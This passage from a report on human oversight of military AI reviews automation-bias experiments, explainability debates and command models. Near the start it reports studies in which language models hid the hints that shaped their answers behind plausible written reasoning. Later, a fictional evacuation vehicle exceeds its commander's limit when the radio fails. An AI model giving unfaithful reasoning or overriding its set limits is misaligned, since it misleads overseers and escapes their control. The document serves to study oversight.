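Newer language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each word they produce depends on the words before it, so the written steps can influence the answer, but they may not. Something in the question may push the model toward a particular answer, and the model may write steps that lead to that answer without mentioning what influenced it. The chain then appears to show how the model reached its answer, although the model would have given the same answer with different steps.

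Researchers can test whether an explanation only reassures by planting an influence on a model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions with the options reordered so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent across 13 tasks.

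The AI company Anthropic tested newer models, built to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. The reasoning tended to be longer when it did not acknowledge the hint. Together with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues, this suggests that readers could be most impressed by some of the least faithful explanations.

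In September 2026, OpenAI said that this kind of reasoning had become harder to monitor in its model GPT-6 Astra.

The tests use planted hints, so they don't show how often reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use, but similar hints could easily occur in a headquarters. Suppose a staff officer asks an AI adviser which of two river crossings to use and mentions that the colonel prefers the northern one. The adviser recommends the northern crossing, citing firmer ground and better cover. Both reasons may be true, but if the adviser would have recommended the southern crossing without that remark, they did not decide the recommendation. The colonel will then read what looks like an independent assessment but repeats his own opinion.

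A planning agent with a readable model, like the scout robot in Wang and colleagues' experiments, can explain a decision with the numbers it used to make it. A language model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. An officer can still check the reasons it gives, such as whether the ground really is firmer, but can't assume that the decision was sound because the reasons are.

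### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Unlike the earlier experiments in this section, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, with about 1,000 in each. They had a few seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

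Participants in the experiment received no explanations of particular answers, but some read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", while others read that testing and training were still going on. People changed their answers slightly more often when the adviser was described as well tested. A real test record is a good reason to trust a machine, but this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the extra willingness to follow it could not improve people's decisions.

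Knowledge of AI had a less predictable effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one index. They estimated that people with the least AI background had a 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. If so, a short introductory course could make soldiers rely more on a machine.

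The curve shows how often people changed their answers, regardless of the quality of the advice, so it does not measure overreliance. Many participants also had good reason to want help. In five practice rounds with no time pressure, they averaged 2.65 right answers, barely better than guessing. A separate analysis offers some evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from around 50 to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

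### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

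Those percentages include the trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

Training in judgement or in AI might explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent, and someone who has recognised the wing shape has a reason to reject wrong advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, so skill is less likely to be the whole explanation. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people learned about AI in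 between, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the average civilian would still answer in much the same way.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description barely affected comparable civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had read. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, so the same habit would leave cadets open to a false assurance from a manufacturer or a headquarters.

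The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 percent of trials and civilians in about 45 percent. These figures are harder to interpret because the study may have counted people as rejecting advice when they were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. With 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it seems to cover nearly all of these rounds, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

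The cadets were students answering a survey, without radio traffic or approaching aircraft. Their results give reason to doubt that soldiers are always more prone to automation bias than civilians, but do not show how either group would react to a persuasive explanation.

### Patriot and Aegis

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks and classifies objects in the air and can engage them automatically. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and continued because units used automated settings by default.

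The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's crew believed the missile was heading for them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

An explanation might not have saved the Tornado. A faithful one might have been that the object was descending towards the crew and had not sent a friendly identification signal. Both statements would probably have been true, and both would have made firing seem right. The crew needed to know that the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a returning friendly jet. An explanation that only lists the evidence for a classification would leave that out.

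The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, is comparable to the Army's Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used these systems. Army practice encouraged Patriot crews to leave decisions to the machine, while the Navy gave people a more active part in running Aegis and deciding when it should act automatically. The report concludes that an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine and training, so that two services with similar technology run different risks.

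This comparison can't isolate the effect of doctrine, since the systems, crews and threats also differed. Giving people more control doesn't always prevent disaster, either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced its output with their own wrong judgement. The Navy's inquiry found, more specifically, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

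The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew disregarded correct information. An explanation that only made crews trust their systems more might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would have made the loss of the Tornado more likely. Kahn and colleagues also warn that procedures can require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A soldier who then follows a wrong recommendation is obeying orders, and no explanation on her screen will change that unless the procedure lets her act on her doubts.

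### Maven and the school in Minab

This question arises on a much larger scale with the Maven Smart System, which the U.S. military uses to find and identify targets. It combines computer vision and other machine learning with data from many sources. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which a team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite press reports that U.S. Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

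Military Times reported in March 2026 that a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was raising concerns about the Pentagon's plans for AI targeting. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning was about AI targeting in general and did not establish who approved the strike on the school or why.

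Maven's extensive use in the war does not establish that it proposed this target. If it supplied information about the building, that information could have been out of date before any algorithm used it, or a person could have misread a correct display. An officer might have approved the target after a careful check, after a glance at a screen, or on a subordinate's word. Each possibility would call for a different change, and only some involve automation bias.

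The strike therefore can't serve as evidence that explanations reassured anyone. Before it could, an investigation would have to establish who put the building on a target list, what Maven displayed about it, and whether that display gave any reasons. It would also have to establish what each person in the approval chain read, how long they had, and whether they could have found out that the building was a school.

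## Which conditions make explanations improve oversight?

To find out that a building is a school, a person needs more than a machine's reasons for striking it. She needs something independent of the machine, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street. She also needs time to use it, and some reason to think the check is worth the trouble. A check is worth making when

p × q × H > c

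where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error, H is the harm of accepting a wrong output, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose, in an invented example, that 5 percent of the scout robot's confident reports are wrong, that a check would reveal four errors in five, and that walking under occupied windows counts as a loss of 100 points. Checking a confident report then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points on average. If the check costs 10 points of delay, the corporal can reasonably skip it, and she will accept every wrong report of this kind. If a better display cuts the cost to 3, she should check every time.

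Most proposals for making explanations useful change one of these quantities, or people's estimate of it. Nearly all the evidence for these proposals comes from civilians working at a screen.

### Answers that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps a person verify the answer. In one example, software reports that a maze has a way out. A person given only that answer has to solve the maze herself or trust the software. If the software also draws the path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

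Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier experiments that tested whether a person and a machine together did better than either alone. In 24 cases, the explanation gave people no real way to check the machine's answer, and usually showed only which words or figures had weighed most in it. The team failed to beat both partners in 21 of these cases. In the other three it succeeded, but so did teams that saw only the machine's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where people could check the answer, the team beat both partners. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when they already knew the results, and these five cases all involved mazes or answering questions.

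They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether a person can use it to verify the answer. If the corporal's tablet shows a photograph of every room, she can check the answer against the photographs even if the software relied on dust on the stairs. The technician who repairs the robot still needs a faithful explanation, as does anyone trying to learn over several months how it goes wrong.

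In the maze, a path that crosses a wall is wrong, but another way out may still exist. Similarly, one photograph of a man with a rifle is enough for the scout robot to prove that a building is occupied. A report of "safe" is harder to verify, and it is also the one that gets people killed when it is wrong. To check it, the corporal would need an account of every room, including the ones the robot never entered.

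Catching an error also doesn't provide the right answer. A corporal who sees that the robot skipped two rooms still has to find out what is in them. Fok and Weld imagine a machine that is right 10 percent of the time and whose answers people can check perfectly. Its help would raise a person's accuracy from 80 percent to 82 percent, or from 50 percent to 55 percent.

The overseer also has to know what a sound answer looks like. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors got 66 percent of the questions wrong and the volunteers 76 percent. When it came with written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. Experience may protect people less against wrong suggestions when those suggestions include written reasoning.

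### The price of a check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested whether people check an AI's answers more when checking takes less effort. Online volunteers in the United States decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first experiment saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw its path highlighted on the maze.

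In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers, and an exploratory analysis found that they were also more accurate overall. Large mazes take a long time to solve, so the path saved them a lot of work.

The explanation's format mattered as much as its content. People accepted more wrong answers when the software wrote the path out as "left, left, up, right" than when it highlighted the same path. They accepted about as many with the written path as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the display turned the path blue after the point where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

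Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their maze software so that its path crossed a wall whenever it was wrong, so the explanation always contained visible proof of the error. The written arguments for wrong law school answers in Bansal's experiment had no such flaw, which may be why they helped so little. The scout robot falls between these cases. If it missed a man behind a closed door, its photograph will show a closed door, and the corporal has to recognise that as a gap in the evidence. Participants in the maze experiments did not have to recognise such a gap while also keeping watch on a street.

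### Doubts and known weak spots

When a system shows its uncertainty, people can see which outputs to check. In Wang's experiments, confidence figures helped volunteers and military college students reject a robot's wrong reports. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern in AI-assisted decisions, where displaying the AI's confidence brought people closer to its answers when it was right and made them rely on it less when it was wrong. The review *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends that systems also explain low confidence so that people know when to check more carefully.

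A machine can convey doubt through its tone of voice, without adding anything to read. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reports an experiment in which 98 undergraduates classified ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with an automated aid that was right only half the time. The aid appeared as a human-like figure or a camera eye, and its voice was flat, varied without meaning, or varied to carry useful information. As the title indicates, the useful information helped people calibrate their trust and the superficial human touches did not. Listening to a tone of voice takes a busy operator almost no extra time, but the tone would be lost if she repeated the message by radio.

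Selective checking can save a lot of time. In the earlier example of 100 "safe" reports, searching every building takes ten hours at six minutes each. Searching only the 20 that the robot marked as uncertain takes two hours and finds ten of the 14 errors.

The other four are the dangerous ones because they look the same on the screen as reliable reports. The corporal therefore needs a second kind of warning, based on testing, such as a standing note that this model misses people behind closed doors. People can easily stop reading a note that never changes, so it would probably work best if it appeared only when the robot had reached a closed door.

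### Deciding before the machine does

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. It may require them to answer first, make them wait, or hide the advice until they ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested all three with online volunteers and analysed data from 199 of them. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 percent of the time and always explained its suggestions.

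| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the questions had wrong suggestions, the averages imply that when the suggestion was right, people chose correctly about 72 percent of the time without forcing and about 67 percent with it. These estimates are rough and the drop may be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing people to think also led them to reject some correct suggestions.

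None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them. The design that took the least effort made people wait 30 seconds on each question. People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate explanations, but not more mentally demanding. Those who enjoy hard thinking seemed to gain more from them, so an army might find that the same screen helps some corporals much more than others.

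Answering first can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42 percent, even after the analysis accounted for who was right. A corporal who is sure the building is empty may keep believing it even when the robot has found someone inside.

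When people check longer AI outputs such as plans, it matters which question they are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and added no mental load. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. In separate interviews, people found the "what if" question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on what users say they like.

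These tests all used civilians. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment also answered before seeing any advice, but so did every other participant, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped them. Civilians may also be poor substitutes for soldiers. Kox's *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* found that attempts to repair trust after an agent's error affected the two groups differently.

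### Practice with a machine that fails

Training can help people judge when a machine is likely to be wrong and what to do about it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested these benefits separately. They formed thirty teams of three, in which one member was secretly a research assistant playing an autonomous agent. Before a series of missions that included failures, some teams had training that emphasised the agent's shortcomings. Others practised coordination with an agent that set an example by passing on information at the right time, and the rest had ordinary training.

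Learning about the agent's shortcomings seemed to adjust people's expectations and keep their trust steady, but those teams did not perform better than teams with ordinary training. Coordination training was associated with better communication and better performance when things went wrong. Johnson and colleagues, in *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, also report that teams with coordination training were more likely to overcome failures in the agent's reasoning. With about ten teams per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from teaching teams about the agent's shortcomings. Still, knowing that a robot misses people behind doors may help a squad little unless someone routinely asks about them.

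*This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reports the trial closest to the scout robot case, using infantry, a real building and a physical robot. Forty infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune first played a video game in which they drove a small tracked robot through corridors, rooms and a courtyard. Nineteen believed they were training the robot's behaviour, and the other 21 believed they were only learning what it could do. The physical robot then searched a courtyard and a building while each Marine watched its camera feed and did a counting task meant to stand in for a squad leader's other work.

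The robot did not actually learn anything; a researcher drove it by remote control. For the Marines who thought they were training it, he imitated choices each had made in the game, such as whether to inspect a cardboard box. These Marines played significantly longer than the other group (about 19 minutes versus 15), but the groups did not differ significantly in their trust ratings (4.79 and 4.96 out of 7) or in how long they watched the robot. Asked beforehand whether they wanted the robot to act autonomously or under remote control, 63 percent of the Marines in the training group and 43 percent in the other group chose autonomy, but with so few Marines the difference could be due to chance.

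The trial recruited only 40 of its planned 50 participants because of a snowstorm and training commitments, but its design is a bigger problem for studying oversight. The procedure included no planned failures, so the Marines had no errors to catch. When the counting task ended, a researcher asked each participant whether he was ready to send Marines into the building, regardless of where the robot was. A future trial could keep the setting, hide a person in one of the rooms for some runs, and record which participants send the squad in.

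### Time and authority to refuse

A check is useless to a soldier who lacks the time to make it or the authority to act on the result. This condition has the least experimental support, perhaps because it seems obvious. The best evidence about time is indirect. Army aviators in Ranes's simulator handed over tasks at the system's suggestion more often when they were busy. No experiment described here compared two groups of soldiers who received the same explanation when only one group could delay the mission.

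*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests that a pilot in combat may benefit more from a recommendation, a short reason, a confidence level and the next action than from a full explanation. It proposes settling beforehand who has authority, through scenario-specific rules and training. A system that suddenly takes control because it classifies the pilot as overloaded may startle the pilot and lose their trust, but one that always waits for lengthy confirmation is little use when the pilot has passed out. For the infantry company, an equivalent rule might let any soldier who reports an unsearched room hold the move for three minutes, and let only the captain shorten the wait.

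DARPA's In the Moment programme uses medical triage to study whether people delegate more readily to a decision-maker, human or machine, whose choices resemble those of people they trust. A commander would have good reason to prefer a machine that weighs risks as he does. But willingness to delegate is a form of reliance, and even a large increase in it wouldn't show that he would take back control when the machine was wrong. A machine modelled on people he trusts could also repeat their mistakes, which are the ones he is least likely to notice.

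### Reviews after the event

Army units hold after-action reviews, in which soldiers compare what they planned with what happened and work out why. After-Action Review for AI adapts this method to help people assess an AI agent. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. He doesn't test whether reviews improve later decisions.

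A review should judge a decision by what the person could have known. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, but it would be odd to call the lender right in one case and wrong in the other. Similarly, a corporal who accepted a well-supported report was not careless just because it proved false. Across a hundred reports, however, the share of false ones she accepted does show how well she catches errors.

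A unit that reviews only its disasters will also miss needless refusals. When the corporal accepts a wrong report, somebody usually finds out, but when she refuses a report and the company takes another street, nobody learns whether the building was empty. Because the unit sees only the accepted errors, it will steadily push its operators towards refusing more. Searching a random sample of the buildings from refused reports later would correct this, but it would take soldiers' time and put them at some risk.

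### The scout robot case at three levels

Researchers at the U.S. Army's laboratory regard much of what follows as unsolved. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) list as an open question how to tailor information to people's roles. They add that methods for learning from human feedback in a hierarchy have so far taken feedback at only one level. The design below illustrates how the conditions might fit together in the invented case and is not tested doctrine.

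| | What the person receives | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Corporal | Pictures from each room, then the verdict, the robot's confidence, the rooms it didn't see and what it is known to miss | Records her own view before the verdict appears, and gets one piece of evidence from outside the robot |
| Neighbouring squad leader | One radio message with the verdict, the confidence, the main doubt and whether anyone checked | Chooses his route and precautions, and asks about any doubt that affects them |
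| Captain | The same message, plus the best evidence against moving, what the corporal checked and whether she formed her view first | Moves, waits or chooses another street, under rules he set before the mission |

This time the tablet shows the corporal pictures from nine of the eleven rooms. It withholds its verdict until she records "unsure, third floor", then displays "safe, 82 percent" and lists two third-floor rooms as unseen behind closed doors. She asks a soldier across the street to watch those windows. He uses binoculars because the captain has warned that the enemy hides under thermal blankets, and a second heat camera could miss a man the first one missed. After three minutes, he reports that a curtain moved.

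The corporal tells the squad leader, "Nobody found, 82 percent, two rooms on the third floor not seen, curtain moving in one." He plans to keep his people off that side of the street. The captain hears the same message, but he also learns that the corporal had doubts before she saw the verdict and that a person, not the robot, saw the curtain, so he can treat that as separate evidence.

All this takes perhaps four minutes before dawn, and may need more of the corporal's attention than she can spare. In Ghosh's experiment, two prompts together worked no better than one, which is a reason not to add more to her screen. If there is no time for a second look, she should say "unchecked", so that the captain knows he is relying only on the robot's report. Here he sends the company down the next street, which adds twenty minutes. A draught may have moved the curtain, and he won't know whether the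 detour was necessary unless someone goes back to search the third floor.

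## Must a commander understand the machine, or is tested reliability enough?

The captain who sent his company down the next street knew the main source of uncertainty in the robot's report, but not how the robot had arrived at 82 percent. Some people want an officer to understand more before he risks lives on a machine's report. Others think he could understand less, if the machine has passed hard tests and someone who knows it well is working beside it. None of the main arguments is based on an experiment with commanders, so a reader has to judge them mostly on their reasoning.

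### The case for requiring an explanation

According to *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and the U.S. Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. The reasoning is that the law expects someone to judge, before an attack, whether the target is military and whether the likely civilian harm is excessive, and nobody can judge that for a weapon whose effects they can't foresee. A system is a "black box" when people know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between, which makes it hard to supervise while it works and hard to investigate afterwards.

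This argument treats understanding and prediction as if they always went together. A 2020 report by Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) shows why prediction is difficult. In a passage that Wood quotes, a drone maps a network of tunnels. It may be extremely reliable, but its operators can't know in advance exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. He argues that what matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do when it meets a particular obstacle.

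People can predict the behavior of many weapons without any explanation. Wood points out that missiles that home in on radar, and guns that shoot down incoming missiles, have followed fairly clear rules for decades, usually without AI. A soldier needs to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado lacked this knowledge, which better training could have given them well beforehand.

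Defenders of explanation rightly reply that a machine can pass its tests for a bad reason. The video-game agent that Druce's team studied seemed to play with skilful strategy until the researchers removed one enemy. An explanation that reveals such a weakness is valuable mainly to the engineers who test the machine before a unit receives it. A captain who learned of the weakness during a battle could do little except stop using the machine.

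The ICRC's public demands in November 2026 also concerned predictability more than explanation. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that it urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict others. An explanation for every decision would not necessarily make a weapon predictable, and a simple weapon could be predictable without any.

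### Handlers instead of users

Wood accepts that explanations have value, but thinks they mostly help people who design systems or diagnose faults. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations until the mission is over. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition under which the weapon might encounter a target. An explanation short enough to read would leave out conditions that turn out to matter.

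An explanation might help when a person can override the machine, but Wood sees several dangers. He describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which one heat map highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky" and another highlighted the parts that supported "transverse flute." The maps looked almost the same, but someone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing. A fuller explanation might expose the problem, but it would take longer to read than combat allows, and a soldier might need an engineer's training to follow it.

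Wood also worries that an army that buys explainable machines may decide that anyone with general training can run them, and treat explainability as a box to tick before deployment. He would rather pair each system, or a small group of linked systems, with a person who knows it well, as armies do with dogs. A handler can't read a dog's mind, but can often tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own Labrador, Buddy. A stranger told that Buddy sniffs faster when food is near would still need to know how fast he normally sniffs.

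Wood's 2026 paper extends this idea to a machine's whole working life. Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system, and would try to trick or break it. They would then take it on operations and stay involved in its repairs. Wood expects them to develop gut feelings about when it will fail, which would help when there is no time to check data. An officer could order a handler to use the system, but the handler would have to judge whether its use was lawful in the conditions on the ground, and halt a strike if it wasn't.

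Experimental support for Wood's view is mixed. Wang's military students were better at naming the robot's faulty parts when they saw no confidence figures, which fits his view, but they were better at rejecting its wrong reports when they saw the figures. Eight short simulated missions gave them far less practice than months of handling would, so a real handler might do much better. Even so, the experiment shows that simple information about a decision can help during a mission, when Wood expects it to help least. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, he concedes that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system or could dull the handler's instincts, and that only research on real teams can settle the matter.

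His main historical example, the USS Vincennes, doesn't settle the question either. Wood blames the crew's overconfidence in their system and a poor interface, whereas Kahn and colleagues say the system had identified the airliner correctly and the crew disregarded it. Both accounts describe people working badly with a machine and with each other, which supports Wood's emphasis on teaming. But a display that clearly showed the aircraft climbing might also have given the crew a reason to stop.

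The comparison with dogs has limits, some of which Wood points out. A dog's mistake is usually limited to that dog and that occasion, whereas a software fault can affect every robot that runs the same program, and a handler who knows only her own robot may take the fault for a quirk. An update can also change how a robot behaves overnight, so that the handler's instincts fit only the old version. She would need to practise again after each major update, and an army would need some way to check that her instincts were sound.

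Soldiers' attachment to their robots is another problem. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who brought a damaged robot in for repair with tears in his eyes, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. Armies buy robots partly to spare soldiers such risks. Wood suggests pairing handlers with software that engineers can move from one robot body to another, so that handlers keep the same partner if a body is lost.

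A battalion commander with 24 robots can't know them all well. Under the handler model, he mostly has to know which handlers to believe, rather than judge each robot himself.

### Intent, limits and a fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues start from the commander's orders and want to replace the idea of meaningful human control. That idea has no agreed definition, but they report four requirements that most versions share. The operator needs training and clear information. There must be a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Engineers must have tested the system thoroughly enough to make it predictable, and people must remain accountable for it from design to retirement.

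They object mainly to the second requirement, that a person must always be able to step in. They argue that the army would lose much of the speed it wanted from autonomy, and that the enemy can attack the radio link needed to intervene. Under meaningful human command, an officer would instead set the purpose and the limits, and the machine would choose how to act within them.

They illustrate this with a fictional casualty evacuation. A wounded soldier needs surgery, but helicopters can't reach him, so the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast but exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.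 It repeats the main points of the mission back to the commander and sets off.

A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour will add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons alive.

The vehicle exceeded the limit its commander had set because it gave more weight to his purpose. Few officers would complain about the difference, since on an hour's journey 5 percent is three minutes and 7 percent is just over four. But if he had set the limit to keep the vehicle away from a minefield, the same choice could have killed the soldier. An officer who sets limits therefore has to know which ones the machine will always obey and which it will break for the sake of his purpose when the radio fails. He doesn't need to see its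 code for this, because engineers could cut the radio in a few hundred trials and tell him what the machine did.

A machine can apply even a simple limit differently from how an officer meant it. Suppose the vehicle meets three obstacles, each adding 4 percent. If it checks each detour separately, it never has to report, yet it arrives 12 percent late. A human driver would probably have called after the second. Repeating the order back won't reveal this misunderstanding unless the commander thinks to ask about it.

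Hepworth and colleagues still want the machine to give its commander transparent and explainable outputs in real time, and to keep its decisions "observable and verifiable". In the story, the vehicle does most of its explaining before departure, when it sets out the risks of each route, and the rest takes a few short messages. That is probably the right time to explain, since the commander can still choose. But while the radio is dead he can observe nothing, and the vehicle's log can help him only afterwards.

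They use the story to revise the earlier assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative all move from "yes and no" to some form of "yes", and only mutual trust stays at "no". The new ratings are generous, because the vehicle in the story was invented to interpret its orders well. The authors admit elsewhere that researchers have not yet defined or measured what it means for a machine to share an understanding. The ratings describe well what engineers should build, but they aren't evidence that anyone has built it.

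### When control is not enough for trust

In their RUSI paper, Balis and O'Neill go further, calling the usual insistence on meaningful human control "no longer an adequate response" to doubts about military AI. They reason that software influences decisions long before anyone approves an action. They ask whether an officer who orders a strike after algorithms have found, sifted and interpreted the data exercises much more human agency than a machine that does the whole process. In missile and cyber defence, an attack can also develop faster than experienced operators can respond.

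They don't expect explanations to fill the gap. They write that an explanation is "a story about a decision", and that a compelling one may be false. They also argue that demanding high explainability keeps armed forces from using more powerful learning systems. Rigorous testing may be enough to justify using a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Without adequate testing, trust in it would be "blind trust", and they acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory way to test systems that learn.

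A large number of tests can provide less assurance than the number suggests. In December 2020, an AI program called ARTUµ controlled the sensors and tactical navigation of a U-2 spy plane while a human pilot flew it. Balis and O'Neill report that the program had gone through more than a million training simulations in just over a month, but those runs could prepare it only for conditions that the simulation included.

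Some arithmetic shows why this matters to the captain. If a robot makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate *p* that the trials can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 1,000 perfect trials, *p* is about 0.3 percent. But if only 20 of those buildings had cellars, the trials can't rule out an error rate of 14 percent for buildings with cellars. A captain who hears "a thousand trials without an error" and sends the robot into a street full of cellars is relying on 20 trials. To avoid this mistake, he needs to know what the testers tried, but he doesn't need to understand the robot's reasoning.

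The machine's own estimate of its reliability is no substitute for testing. Balis and O'Neill cite a Defense One report about an Air Force targeting system that estimated its success rate at 90 percent when the real figure was closer to 25 percent.

One scheme multiplies together the kinds of trust that a system needs, from trust in its purpose to trust in the organisation around it, so if any one of them is zero, overall trust is zero. This explains why a well-tested system may sit unused in a headquarters where staff distrust its data. But the scheme describes only how much people trust a machine, and they could trust it in every one of these ways and still be wrong.

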